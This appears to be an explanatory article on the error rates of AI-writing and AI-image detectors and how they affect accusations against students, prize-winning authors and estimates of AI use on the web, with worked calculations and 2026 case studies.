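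The formula for precision shows why. Suppose a detector has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80% in two groups. AI wrote 5% of the first group's texts and 20% of the second's. Of 10,000 texts from each group:

| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 400 | 1,600 |
| False flags | 95 | 80 |
| Precision | 81% | 95% |

An honest writer runs the same 1% risk in both groups, but almost one flag in five is wrong in the first group, compared with about one in twenty in the second. To equalize precision without changing the TPR, the detector needs different FPRs. Rearranging the formula gives

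FPR = TPR × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision].

The first group's FPR would have to fall to 0.21% for both groups to have a precision of 95.2%, and this detector may be unable to achieve that without catching less AI text. If a precision of 80.8% were the target for both, the second group's FPR could rise to 4.75%. Honest writers in that group would then be almost five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as honest writers in the first, only because more of their peers used AI.

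Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version of this conflict in 2017 while studying tools that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a related proof about risk scores the same year. The conflict disappears if prevalence is the same in every group or if the detector makes no errors. Jung and colleagues accept that no threshold method can satisfy every fairness measure at once, so they aim for smaller gaps on several.

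When detector results are used to accuse people, limiting each group's false positive rate is the better rule, because it protects honest writers whatever their peers do. The institution still needs to calculate each group's precision, usually for a range of plausible rates of AI use, since it doesn't know the true rates.

Some methods directly limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) does this for detectors that have a model rewrite a text and then compare the two versions. The proof requires a symmetry between originals and rewrites that real models don't exactly provide, so a user would still need to check that the limit holds on work of known origin. Even if it holds overall, the share of wrong flags may be higher in some groups.

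### Unknown, protected and numerous groups

A platform or journal often can't set a separate threshold for each writer group because it doesn't know who belongs to which group. It can still audit the detector by group, using volunteers who disclose their first language or a disability, and then choose a common threshold strict enough for the group with the highest FPR. In the invented example, that threshold is 0.9 for all writers. This policy requires no personal information when the detector is in use, but it catches 690 AI-made texts instead of 870.

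The institution can also set thresholds by properties of the text, such as length, language and genre. *MoSEs* (2025) estimates a threshold for each text from features of its style. This could help a native speaker who writes plainly as much as a learner of English. But people can ask an AI to write in whatever style has the most lenient threshold, so a tester should include AI-generated texts that imitate each style.

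Recalibration alone can't solve the problem for a detector whose scores depend only on predictability. Smirnov proves that, at a given TPR, a rule that ignores who wrote the text can equalize the FPRs only by flagging texts at random.

Setting thresholds by group may also be unfair or unlawful. If the threshold depended on first language, two students could submit the same essay and only one would be flagged. Students would have a reason to misstate their background, and anti-discrimination law in some countries may forbid different treatment based on ethnicity or disability, even when it is meant to protect a group. But a common threshold can flag honest language learners several times as often as honest native speakers, which is also unfair and may raise legal questions.

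An institution can avoid much of this conflict by using group membership to test the detector but not to judge anyone's work. It must still handle the data lawfully, and Mandap and colleagues note that testers need authorized access to any attribute they use to form strata.

Finally, the number of strata grows quickly. Four genres, three lengths, five languages and two writer groups make 120 combinations, which would require 36,000 texts at 300 each. Testing more strata also makes it more likely that at least one result is wrong. If an institution calculates a 95% upper limit for each of 20 strata, each with a 5% chance of being too low, and the samples are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one limit is too low. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the tester needs about 600 texts without a false flag in each stratum, instead of 300, to support "below 1%".

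Few institutions could test every combination, and most don't need to. They can start with the strata that contain most of their work and those where earlier studies found high error rates, such as short texts and unsupported languages. They can test each attribute separately, then add combinations of two risks, such as short texts by learners of English. Combining similar strata reduces the number of texts needed but can hide differences between them. If an institution can't collect enough human-written texts for a stratum, it should record that stratum as untested and not use the detector there to accuse anyone.

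## Acting on a result about one person or one item

A flag on one person's work is evidence that AI wrote it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the detector flags human work of the same kind. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the essays in each of two strata, and a detector catches 80% of the AI-made essays in both. For every 1,000 essays in a stratum:

| FPR in the stratum | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
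|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80 | 4.5 | 95% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Two students with the same score can therefore deserve very different treatment. A flagged student in the first stratum probably used AI, but slightly more than half of the flagged students in the second wrote their own essays. A teacher who sees only the score can't tell which stratum a student is in.

Odds make the calculation easier to apply to a single case. A flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the text by the TPR divided by the FPR, which is 160 in the first stratum and 8 in the second. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 9, so the flag raises them to 160 to 9 (a probability of 95%) in the first stratum and 8 to 9 (47%) in the second. Precision in the second stratum would be 14% if AI wrote 2% of the essays instead of 10%, and 77% if it wrote 30%.

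Depending on the product, a score of "100% AI" may be a classifier's output or the share of passages that the detector flagged. Neither is the probability that AI wrote the text, because neither accounts for how common AI-written text is or for the detector's false positive rate on that kind of writing.

### Testing the same person repeatedly

A student may submit dozens of texts during a degree, and the detector could falsely flag any of them. If errors on different texts are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n texts is 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ.

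| FPR | 1 text | 10 texts | 40 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |

If a university opened a case on every flag from a detector with a 1% false positive rate, it would accuse about a third of its honest students at least once by the time each had submitted 40 texts.

If the detector reacts to a writer's habitual style, the errors fall on fewer people. In the extreme case, a detector with an FPR of 1% flags everything written by one student in a hundred and nothing written by the other 99. Far fewer honest students then face an accusation, but that one student faces it 40 times, and each new flag seems to confirm the earlier ones.

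In the stratum with an FPR of 10%, one flag gives a 47% chance of AI use. Suppose the detector flags two essays by the same student, and that students who use AI do so for both. If errors are independent, the chance that the student used AI rises to 88%. If errors always recur for the same writers, the chance is 42%, so the second flag doesn't strengthen the evidence.

Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a British student whose work was flagged more than once. The student said that the software had flagged an earlier essay and that they were later cleared. A university would do better to treat that earlier mistake as a reason to trust the detector less on the student's writing than to count the new flag as a second offense.

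An investigator can look for recurring errors by running the detector on work that the same person wrote under supervision. If the detector flags that work too, its flag on the disputed text is weak evidence of AI use. A clean result is less informative, because ten supervised texts without a flag are compatible with an FPR of up to 26% for that writer, and people may write differently in an exam.

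Writers can also test their own work. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who runs his articles through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so that they would pass. Someone who used AI can do the same, so a passing score is weaker evidence of human writing when the writer had access to the detector.

### The Caine Prize

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story, "The Blue Fighter". Days later, *The Atlantic* published an article by Vauhini Vara suggesting that AI had written it. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had flagged all of the story except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI.

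Pangram did not flag the poem, which was the only part of the document that Kundizeza did not write. The result would have been the same if the detector had been reacting to his style, so the exception does not show that Pangram could separate human from AI writing within the document. For the same reason, the many flagged passages do not confirm each other, just as repeated flags on one student do not.

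The prize's trustees opened a review on October 11 and announced the outcome a month later. According to the Caine Prize, the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, which first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analyzed the metadata of his drafts. Kundizeza had created four Word documents before the final submission, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and had worked on the story from April to June 2025. He and his publisher also supplied documents showing how the story developed, and the review noted that he had communicated extensively with the poet who inspired it. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stands.

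These records show how the story came about, which a detector can't determine from the finished text. Two months of drafting is easier to explain if Kundizeza wrote the story than if a model did. The records gave the reviewers much better evidence than a detector score, but they aren't conclusive. A person can retype or revise a model's output over many hours, and the prize's statement doesn't describe how the wording changed between drafts.

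The prize has also changed its rules for 2027. Publishers and shortlisted writers must make declarations about AI, and the prize will give judges guidance on raising concerns and publish its procedure for reviewing them.

### How much a low error rate proves

*The Atlantic* defended its article, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The magazine argued that raising the possibility of AI use was in the public interest because Pangram had rated the story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human.

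The comparison is some evidence that Pangram does not generally flag Caine-winning fiction. But with no false flags in a sample of 25 human texts, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 11%. The earlier stories may also have been in Pangram's training data, labeled as human.

Pangram's own figures are far lower. The Week reports the company's claim of one error in 24,000 cases. Its chief executive, Max Spero, has put the rate at one false flag in 10,000 human texts, according to *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다* (송, 2026), a report on the Korean news site Wikitree. Outside tests support a low rate but are too small to confirm one this low. Epoch AI, for example, found that Pangram falsely flagged none of 495 human passages.

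The accusers' case depends on whether such a rate holds for stories like Kundizeza's. Suppose AI wrote 5% of recent prize-winning stories and Pangram flags 90% of them.

| FPR on human stories of this kind | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 99.8% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 11% | 30% |

At the company's false positive rate, a flag would be very strong evidence of AI use, and a critic would need a good reason to dismiss it. At a rate of 1%, about one in six flagged winners would be innocent.

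The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Pangram is not an oracle* that high test accuracy doesn't prove a detector is right about a particular text. Accuracy is an average over many texts. She adds that testers have to consider false accusations and missed AI text together, since a program that always answers "authentic" never makes a false accusation.

She criticizes Pangram for publishing case studies that each give only one of the two. In one, the detector classified 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash as fully AI-generated. In another, it flagged none of the 25,996 human essays in PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of American student writing. Both studies used Pangram 4. If they also used the same settings, the two results show that the detector doesn't give every text the same answer, but the two sets of texts may differ in genre as well as origin.

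Bender is also suspicious of the zero. Perfect results often mean that something is wrong with a test, such as test texts that were also in the training data, which is possible here because PERSUADE is a public collection. But a sound test could also produce a zero. A detector with an FPR of one in 24,000 would have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the essays, and one with an FPR of one in 10,000 would have a 7% chance. Taken at face value, the result supports an FPR below about 0.012% on American school essays, but it is much weaker evidence about literary fiction from Zimbabwe.

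Her most serious criticism is of a Pangram case study headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", whose only evidence is Pangram's scores. Such a study can't reveal false flags on prize-winning fiction, because it treats every flag as correct.

Spero himself has warned users not to take results at face value, and says many people seem to think Pangram is perfectly accurate. Pangram correctly classifies only 65.17% of texts that mix human and AI writing, so it may label a story "100% AI" when a person wrote it and then asked a model to edit it. Whether that editing broke a prize's rules is a separate question from whether a person wrote the story.

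### The CBC prizes and other literary disputes

A similar dispute began in November 2026 over two prizes from CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. Larah Luna had won the short story prize in May with "A Season of Crows", and Adam Keith Johnston won the poetry prize on November 26 with "The Hydrangea". The next day, the newsletter *Discordia Review* reported that Pangram rated both works 100% AI-generated. On December 1, the detector company Originality.ai published scores of 97% for the story and 88% for the poem. The literature professor David Gaertner points out in his essay *Defending the Human* (Trace & Address, 2026) that both accusers attached caveats, but people mostly shared the percentages.

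Both writers deny using AI in CityNews Vancouver's *CBC literary prize dispute sparks another debate over AI allegations* (2026). Luna said her story grew out of grief for her mother. Johnston said he developed the poem from chapters of an autobiography, stripping back the language as he went. The editor of the *Discordia Review*, who had tested the works after a reader's tip, said he couldn't be certain whether either writer had used AI and called for CBC to investigate. A CBC spokesperson would not say on December 4 whether the broadcaster was reviewing the entries, and it had announced no review by December 7.

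Agreement between two companies' detectors is stronger evidence than one score, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. Both detectors might react to the same spare style. Originality.ai also reported that it classed only one of 35 CBC short stories, Luna's, as likely AI. If people wrote the other 34, that result supports an FPR below about 8% on such stories. It doesn't help in judging the poem, because poetry is a different genre that few detector tests cover.

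CBC's procedure does little to settle the matter. At least five established writers read each shortlisted work, and finalists sign a waiver saying they used no AI. The rules also disqualify anyone who can't give "adequate proof" of eligibility, but they don't specify what would prove human authorship, who may demand proof or what would prompt a demand. Gaertner argues that, as a result, Johnston has had to offer his private grief as evidence. An accusation can do this harm whether or not it turns out to be true.

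The Commonwealth Foundation reviewed allegations against Jamir Nazir, a winner of its 2026 short story prize, and found them unfounded. In September, the Académie Goncourt dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien from the longlist for France's leading literary prize, over allegations of AI use and separate claims of plagiarism. *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026) reports that his Quebec publisher cut ties with him in October after finding what it considered evidence of AI use. The publisher said that document metadata, the kind of evidence that helped clear Kundizeza, pointed to AI. Orélien denies using AI.

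None of these cases shows how often detectors are wrong. Suppose critics run 2,000 human-written prize winners through a detector with an FPR of 0.5%. They should expect ten false flags, all of which may become news stories, while the 1,990 correct results attract no attention. Readers may then conclude that the detector is useless if reviews clear the ten writers, or that AI writes prize-winning fiction if reviews clear nobody. The press may also never report on a writer who quietly admits to using AI. Estimating the FPR would require the total number of human works tested, and estimating precision would require reliable findings on every flagged work.

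Who gets accused also depends on whose work critics choose to check. Many of the writers accused in 2026 were Black, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the accusations racist. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false flags on writing by non-native English speakers. Both could be right, because even a detector with the same FPR for everyone will give Black writers twice as many false flags per person if critics check their work twice as often as other writers' work.

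### Universities and courts

Courts in these cases have mostly examined whether universities followed a fair procedure, rather than whether detectors work. In January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled a New York university's finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism. Turnitin had given his essay an AI score of 100%. Newby said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but had not used AI to write the essay. He submitted results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

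The professor who accused Newby later wrote to him that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged Newby to object again. The judge thought this email undermined the accusation. She also found that the university gave Newby no chance to have an adviser of his choice, did not consider his detector results, and had the same official issue the decision and handle the appeal. She ordered the university to erase the violation from Newby's record.

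She did not decide whether Turnitin is accurate or whether Newby used AI. In court papers described by Newsday, Adelphi called Turnitin reliable and accurate, and said that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and his own experience. Newby's two results have to be weighed in a fair hearing, but they are weak evidence on their own. His parents chose the detectors, and a detector that misses a lot of AI text will often return 0%.

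Adelphi's conduct code requires a finding to rest on a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning that the violation must be more likely than not. In the example at the start, a flag in the stratum with an FPR of 10% doesn't meet that standard by itself, because precision there is 47%, but a flag in the other stratum does, because precision there is 95%. Even so, a university that punished everyone flagged in that second stratum would punish one honest student for about every 18 who had used AI, so a more serious penalty calls for stronger evidence.

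The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an exam he took in August 2024. Faculty members said that his answers showed signs of AI. The state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026, finding that substantial evidence supported the university (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). A federal court had dismissed a related suit in October 2025, finding that Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and an appeal (LCW, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*). The reported evidence in his case was the faculty's judgment of terminology and style, so neither court endorsed detectors.

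A university can also punish a student for something other than the AI use it first alleged. Archer's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* describes a non-native English speaker whom a university suspended for a year, reportedly for not being forthcoming during the investigation. A federal judge refused to lift the suspension while the student's lawsuit continued. An investigator who treats a flag as proof from the start may mistake an honest denial for a lack of candor.

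In Britain, the student ombudsman (OIA) upheld the complaint of the student whose earlier essay the software had wrongly flagged. It found that the university had not properly considered the student's evidence, including notes and planning for the essay. The university then reconsidered the case and decided there had been no misconduct. Times Higher Education also reports a successful appeal by an international student who received a mark of zero after Turnitin reported "substantial amounts" of AI-generated text. That student admitted using Grammarly but believed the rules allowed it. A detector can't establish which tool someone used, whether the rules allowed it or whether the person knew the rules.

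Some universities have stopped using detectors for misconduct cases. Washington State University, which already barred instructors from using any detector as their only evidence, canceled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors from Vice Provost Bill Davis (2026), names six other universities that had banned the detector's use for academic integrity, including Berkeley and Michigan State.

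Davis calculated that a false positive rate of 1% would have produced about 1,485 false flags on the 148,547 pieces of work that Turnitin checked in the fall of 2024, assuming that students wrote all of them. If AI had written 10% of them, there would still have been about 1,337. He also reported that 33% of the hearing board's AI cases from 2023 to 2025 ended in a "not responsible" finding because the accuser had submitted a detector result without other evidence. That percentage is not a false positive rate, because the board found only that these cases were unproved, and some of the students may have used AI.

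Davis also objected that students could not see Turnitin's result before their instructor did, so they could not explain a problem in advance. Showing students the score earlier would let them do so, but it would also let those who used AI revise their work until it passed.

A teacher's suspicion may not be independent support for a flag. Davis cites research in which even experienced AI users wrongly flagged at least 4% of human texts, and a person may react to the same plain or formal style as the software. Knowing the score may also influence the reader. Trace & Address cites sixteen experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, in which more than 27,000 readers rated the same poems and stories lower when told that a machine had written them. Those experiments measured appreciation, not judgments about authorship, but they are a good reason to have a second reader assess the work before seeing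 the score.

### Labels and claims of authenticity

Labeling an image "AI-generated" is a public claim about its origin, and the person who made the image may have no chance to contest it. Even with a good detector, many of these labels can be wrong. On *WildAIGC-Bench*, the best system caught 60% of AI images and flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs. If a platform used a detector with those rates and 2% of its uploads were AI-made, 57% of its labels would be on genuine photographs.

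A false "AI-generated" label can discredit a real photograph of a war or a disaster. People can also exploit public awareness of fakes to dismiss authentic evidence, a problem known as the "liar's dividend".

A label can also mislead when AI altered only a small part of a picture. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs they had only retouched with AI tools, and the company changed the wording to "AI info". *Unspectacular Feed* interviewed a creator who had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator had not disclosed this, expecting viewers to assume that AI had made the whole post.

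The opposite claim, that a picture is authentic because a detector found no AI, depends on how many AI images the detector misses. The share of unflagged items that are in fact AI-made is

prevalence × (1 − TPR) ÷ [prevalence × (1 − TPR) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)].

Suppose a newsroom checks disputed photographs, half of which are AI-made. If its detector has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1.6%, 29% of the pictures that pass will be AI-made. Another detector on the same benchmark has a TPR of 23% and an FPR of 1.7%, and 44% of the pictures it passes will be AI-made. The second detector rarely flags a genuine photograph, but a clean result from it only lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to 44%. Detectors miss partly edited photographs even more often, so the newsroom should not present "no AI detected" as a statement that such a photograph is authentic.

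Platforms base many of their labels on other evidence, such as uploaders' declarations and the technical marks that some generators add. *Unspectacular Feed* reports an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded content with standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of it and commonly removed the signals after upload. In a separate sample of deepfakes that experts had identified, 33% had a platform label. A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is real.

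Viewers may treat a label about how a picture was made as evidence of whether the accompanying claim is true. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made pictures, and to doubt true claims accompanied by pictures with an AI label.

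The European Union's AI Act requires some labeling. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can read, except for certain standard edits. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, though the requirements are lighter for evidently artistic, fictional or satirical works. Those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

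Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add machine-readable marking, so those providers should check the current text for their deadline.

The duties concern what providers and users know about their own output, so they don't require anyone to use a detector to guess the origin of someone else's work. An unmarked item may still be AI-generated, because an exemption may apply or someone may have removed the mark.

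### Drafts, watermarks and signed metadata

Other evidence can show things that a detector score can't, though each kind has its own weaknesses.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detector score | How closely the finished item resembles typical AI output | Some kinds of human work resemble it too, and some AI work does not |
| Drafts and edit history | How the work developed and how long it took | A person can retype AI output; honest writers may paste in text from elsewhere or keep no drafts |
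| Interview | Whether the person can explain the work and the choices in it | Nerves, disability or a second language can make an honest person unconvincing |
| Watermark | That a particular generator probably produced or processed some of the content | It may not show how much; editing can remove it, and many systems add none |
| Signed metadata | Who signed a record of the file's history, and whether anyone has altered that record since | The signer's statement may be false or incomplete; a screenshot loses the record |

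A valid watermark or signature usually deserves more weight than a detector score, because its false positive rate does not depend on the writer's style or the picture's subject. But it must still be relevant to the question being decided. A student's essay may carry a model's watermark because the student used the model for permitted proofreading. A camera's signature can show that the camera took a photograph, but the photograph may be of an AI image on a screen.

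Drafts are often the best evidence available for written work, and an investigator can use odds to combine them with a flag. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of honest students and 10% of those who used AI could produce a convincing edit history. A convincing history would then divide the odds of AI use by eight. In the stratum with an FPR of 10%, the odds would fall from 8 to 9 back to 1 to 9, and the chance of AI use from 47% to 10%, the same as before the flag. In the stratum with an FPR of 0.5%, the chance would fall from 95% to 69%, and the investigator would have good reason to continue. The calculation assumes that students who used AI are equally likely to produce a convincing history whether or not the detector catches them.

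With the same invented rates, a student's failure to produce a history multiplies the odds that they used AI by 4.5. But many people write by hand, overwrite their files or work in programs that save no versions. An institution that intends to hold missing drafts against people should tell them, before they start writing, to keep their drafts.

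## Estimating how much AI a population uses

Many published figures for AI use are the share of items a detector flagged. That share includes items flagged by mistake and leaves out AI-made items the detector missed, so it may be higher or lower than the true share. It can also differ between two groups that use AI equally.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

As explained earlier, the share flagged is prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR. Solving for prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

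prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

If the share of items flagged is below the false positive rate (FPR), the estimated share of AI-made items is negative. Either the collection contains almost no AI-made items or the FPR used in the estimate is too high for that kind of content.

Analysts can often measure the FPR on old content but have no reliable TPR. Assuming a TPR of 100% then gives the lowest prevalence that fits the data. For example, if a detector with an FPR of 2% flags 12% of a collection, AI made at least (12 − 2) ÷ (100 − 2), or 10.2%, of it, ignoring sampling error.

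An accurate FPR matters more than an accurate TPR until AI-made items are the majority. If the analyst's FPR is one percentage point too low, the estimate will be too high by about (1 − prevalence) ÷ (TPR − FPR) points. If the TPR is one point too high, the estimate will be too low by about prevalence ÷ (TPR − FPR) points. With a prevalence of 10%, an FPR of 6% and a TPR of 60%, the FPR error makes the estimate about 1.7 points too high, while the TPR error makes it about 0.2 points too low.

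The correction works for comparisons only if each stratum has its own rates. In this example, AI made 10% of the items in both strata:

| | Stratum A | Stratum B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1% | 6% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| Share flagged | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Estimate using pooled rates (3.5% and 75%) | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Estimate using each stratum's own rates | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Judging by the flags alone, people in stratum B appear to use slightly more AI. This difference is false, and correcting with pooled rates widens it from 1.5 percentage points to about 2. If the strata are equal in size, the pooled estimates still average 10%, so an analyst who checked only the overall figure would find nothing wrong.

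### Five million web pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated AI use on the web with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They sampled 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public web archive.

Open Pangram, a free model from the company behind Pangram, scored every page. Binoculars also scored the pages that were at least partly in English. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 were the controls. They came from the same archive as the later pages, so they had similar page templates and text-extraction errors, which a set of clean essays would lack.

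The researchers had set the English thresholds to give an FPR of 1% on labelled test texts. The FPRs on the old web pages were usually much higher. All rows except the last cover only English pages.

| Old pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
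| At least 1,800 characters | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

An analyst relying only on flags would have concluded that commercial sites used more AI than universities before 2022 if they used Open Pangram, and the opposite if they used Binoculars. Bilingual pages make up about a quarter of the eligible web, so Open Pangram's errors on them would add about seven percentage points of false flags to an uncorrected total. False flags clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates caused some of them.

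Some of the old pages might have contained early AI text. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, on 20,100 of them. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages, while Pangram 4 flagged only two others. Open Pangram's flags were therefore almost certainly errors.

If the pages were independent, two false flags in 20,100 pages would support a false positive rate below about 0.03% for Pangram 4. This is strong evidence about old web pages, although Pangram 4 may have been trained on some of them. The researchers did not use Pangram 4 for the main estimate because it is billed by the word and tends to miss the same AI texts as Open Pangram. On the RAID benchmark, it missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram had missed, but 4% of those that Open Pangram had caught.

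### Test data that resembles the training data

The researchers couldn't use old pages to measure a detector's true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI text it catches, so they used labelled collections. Pangram had trained the open model on part of one collection, EditLens. The model did almost perfectly on the part held back for testing, but that result is weak evidence of its TPR on other material.

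Open Pangram's TPR on fully AI-written English text was 89.9% with EditLens included in the test data and 72.5% without it. Using the higher figure in the Rogan–Gladen correction would make the estimated prevalence about 20% too low. Visokay and colleagues therefore left EditLens out when measuring Open Pangram but kept it for Binoculars, which isn't trained on labelled examples. Anyone using a vendor's TPR should ask which collections supplied the detector's training data, because even new test texts from those collections can inflate the TPR.

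Open Pangram's TPR was only 36.3% for languages other than English. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so a better detector could recognize many that Open Pangram missed. The 36.3% is only a rough estimate of Open Pangram's TPR on web pages, because the AI texts came from models of about 2023 and 55.5% of the sampled non-English pages were in languages that the validation texts did not cover.

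### From flags to an estimate

The researchers sorted pages by language, length, domain type and how central the website is in the web's network of links. For each kind of page, their model treats the true origin as unknown and calculates how likely each combination of detector flags would be with and without AI having written or edited the text. With one detector and fixed error rates, the model reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

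The full model estimates prevalence and error rates together, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the interval around the prevalence estimate. It is also hierarchical, so estimates for rare kinds of page draw partly on data from similar, more common kinds. The researchers weighted the results to match the mix of eligible pages in each snapshot.

They estimated that 23.6% of eligible pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share varied widely:

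| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The share was 11.6% on the most central websites and 27.5% on the least central. Differences in the mix of pages explain little of these gaps. When the researchers gave every type of domain the same mix of languages, lengths and centrality, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed only from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

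### What the web estimate assumes

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is narrow because it was calculated as if the model's main assumptions were true. The study has no web pages from after 2021 that are known to be human-written, so a rise in flags could mean more AI text or a higher false positive rate. The model lets each error rate shift once after 2021 and then holds it constant. Fourteen other versions that kept this assumption or varied its details gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

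In a smaller pilot, the researchers let the error rates drift gradually instead of shifting once. They could not tell from the data which version was better, but the drift version's estimate for the end of the period ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The total therefore depends on an assumption about how the error rates changed, which only newer pages of known origin could test.

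The fitted TPRs also differ from the measured ones. For some kinds of English page, the paper reports a difference of 0.97 between TPR and FPR. A detector's TPR can't be lower than that difference, so Open Pangram's fitted TPR on English pages must have been at least 97% before the shift and at least 93% after it. If the measured TPR of 72.5% were right for web pages, the estimate for English pages would be roughly 30% higher. TPRs on the labelled collections ranged from 66% to 100%, so they do little to show which figure is right.

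The model probably also made the opposite error, overestimating AI use by counting some of Open Pangram's false flags as real. It estimated that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages contained AI text in 2019, depending on how central the website was, but Pangram 4's results suggest that the true share was close to zero.

The second detector, Binoculars, does little to resolve these doubts. The model assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent for pages of the same origin. This held for human text, where both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same old English pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, but on AI text they tended to miss the same items. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate relies mostly on Open Pangram.

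The main differences between groups are more certain than the total. In every version of the model that allowed a shift and let prevalence change over time, .com had the highest share, .edu and .gov had the lowest, and English-only pages exceeded pages without English by 14.6 to 19.9 percentage points. The size of the language gap is uncertain because only one detector scored the non-English pages, and the estimate for those pages fell as the model allowed that detector's TPR to shift further.

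The comparison by length is weaker. The estimated share was 30.2% for long pages and 15.2% for short ones, but the model used the same TPR for every length. If Open Pangram's TPR is about half as high on short pages as on long ones, the true shares could be equal.

### How large an error could erase a gap

Most studies lack a TPR for each group they compare. An analyst can still ask how unequal the TPRs would have to be to explain the result. The correction can be rearranged as

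share flagged − FPR = prevalence × (TPR − FPR).

If two groups use AI equally, each group's flagged share minus its FPR is proportional to its TPR − FPR. When both FPRs are close to zero, a group whose flagged share is three times the other's must have either about three times the TPR or a higher prevalence of AI use.

Four studies compare groups in this way. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English web pages for the Pew Research Center. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and on opinion pieces going back to 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used GPTZero on applications to a master's program that prohibited AI. *Who is using AI to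 code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier and applied it to 31 million Python functions on GitHub.

The last column below shows how many times higher TPR − FPR would have to be in the first group to explain the gap if both groups used AI equally. For the web pages, the calculation subtracts the 2021 flag rates. In the other rows, it assumes both groups' FPRs are close to zero.

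| Comparison | First group | Second group | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .edu pages, early 2026 | 9.4% | 1.0% | 15 |
| Opinion pieces and other articles in three national papers | 4.6% | 0.7% | 6 |
| Newspaper articles in other languages and in English | 31.0% | 8.0% | 4 |
| Python functions from the US and China | 30.1% | 11.7% | 2.6 |
| International and domestic applicants | 69.3% | 38.6% | 1.8 |
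| Python functions from the US and Germany | 30.1% | 24.3% | 1.2 |

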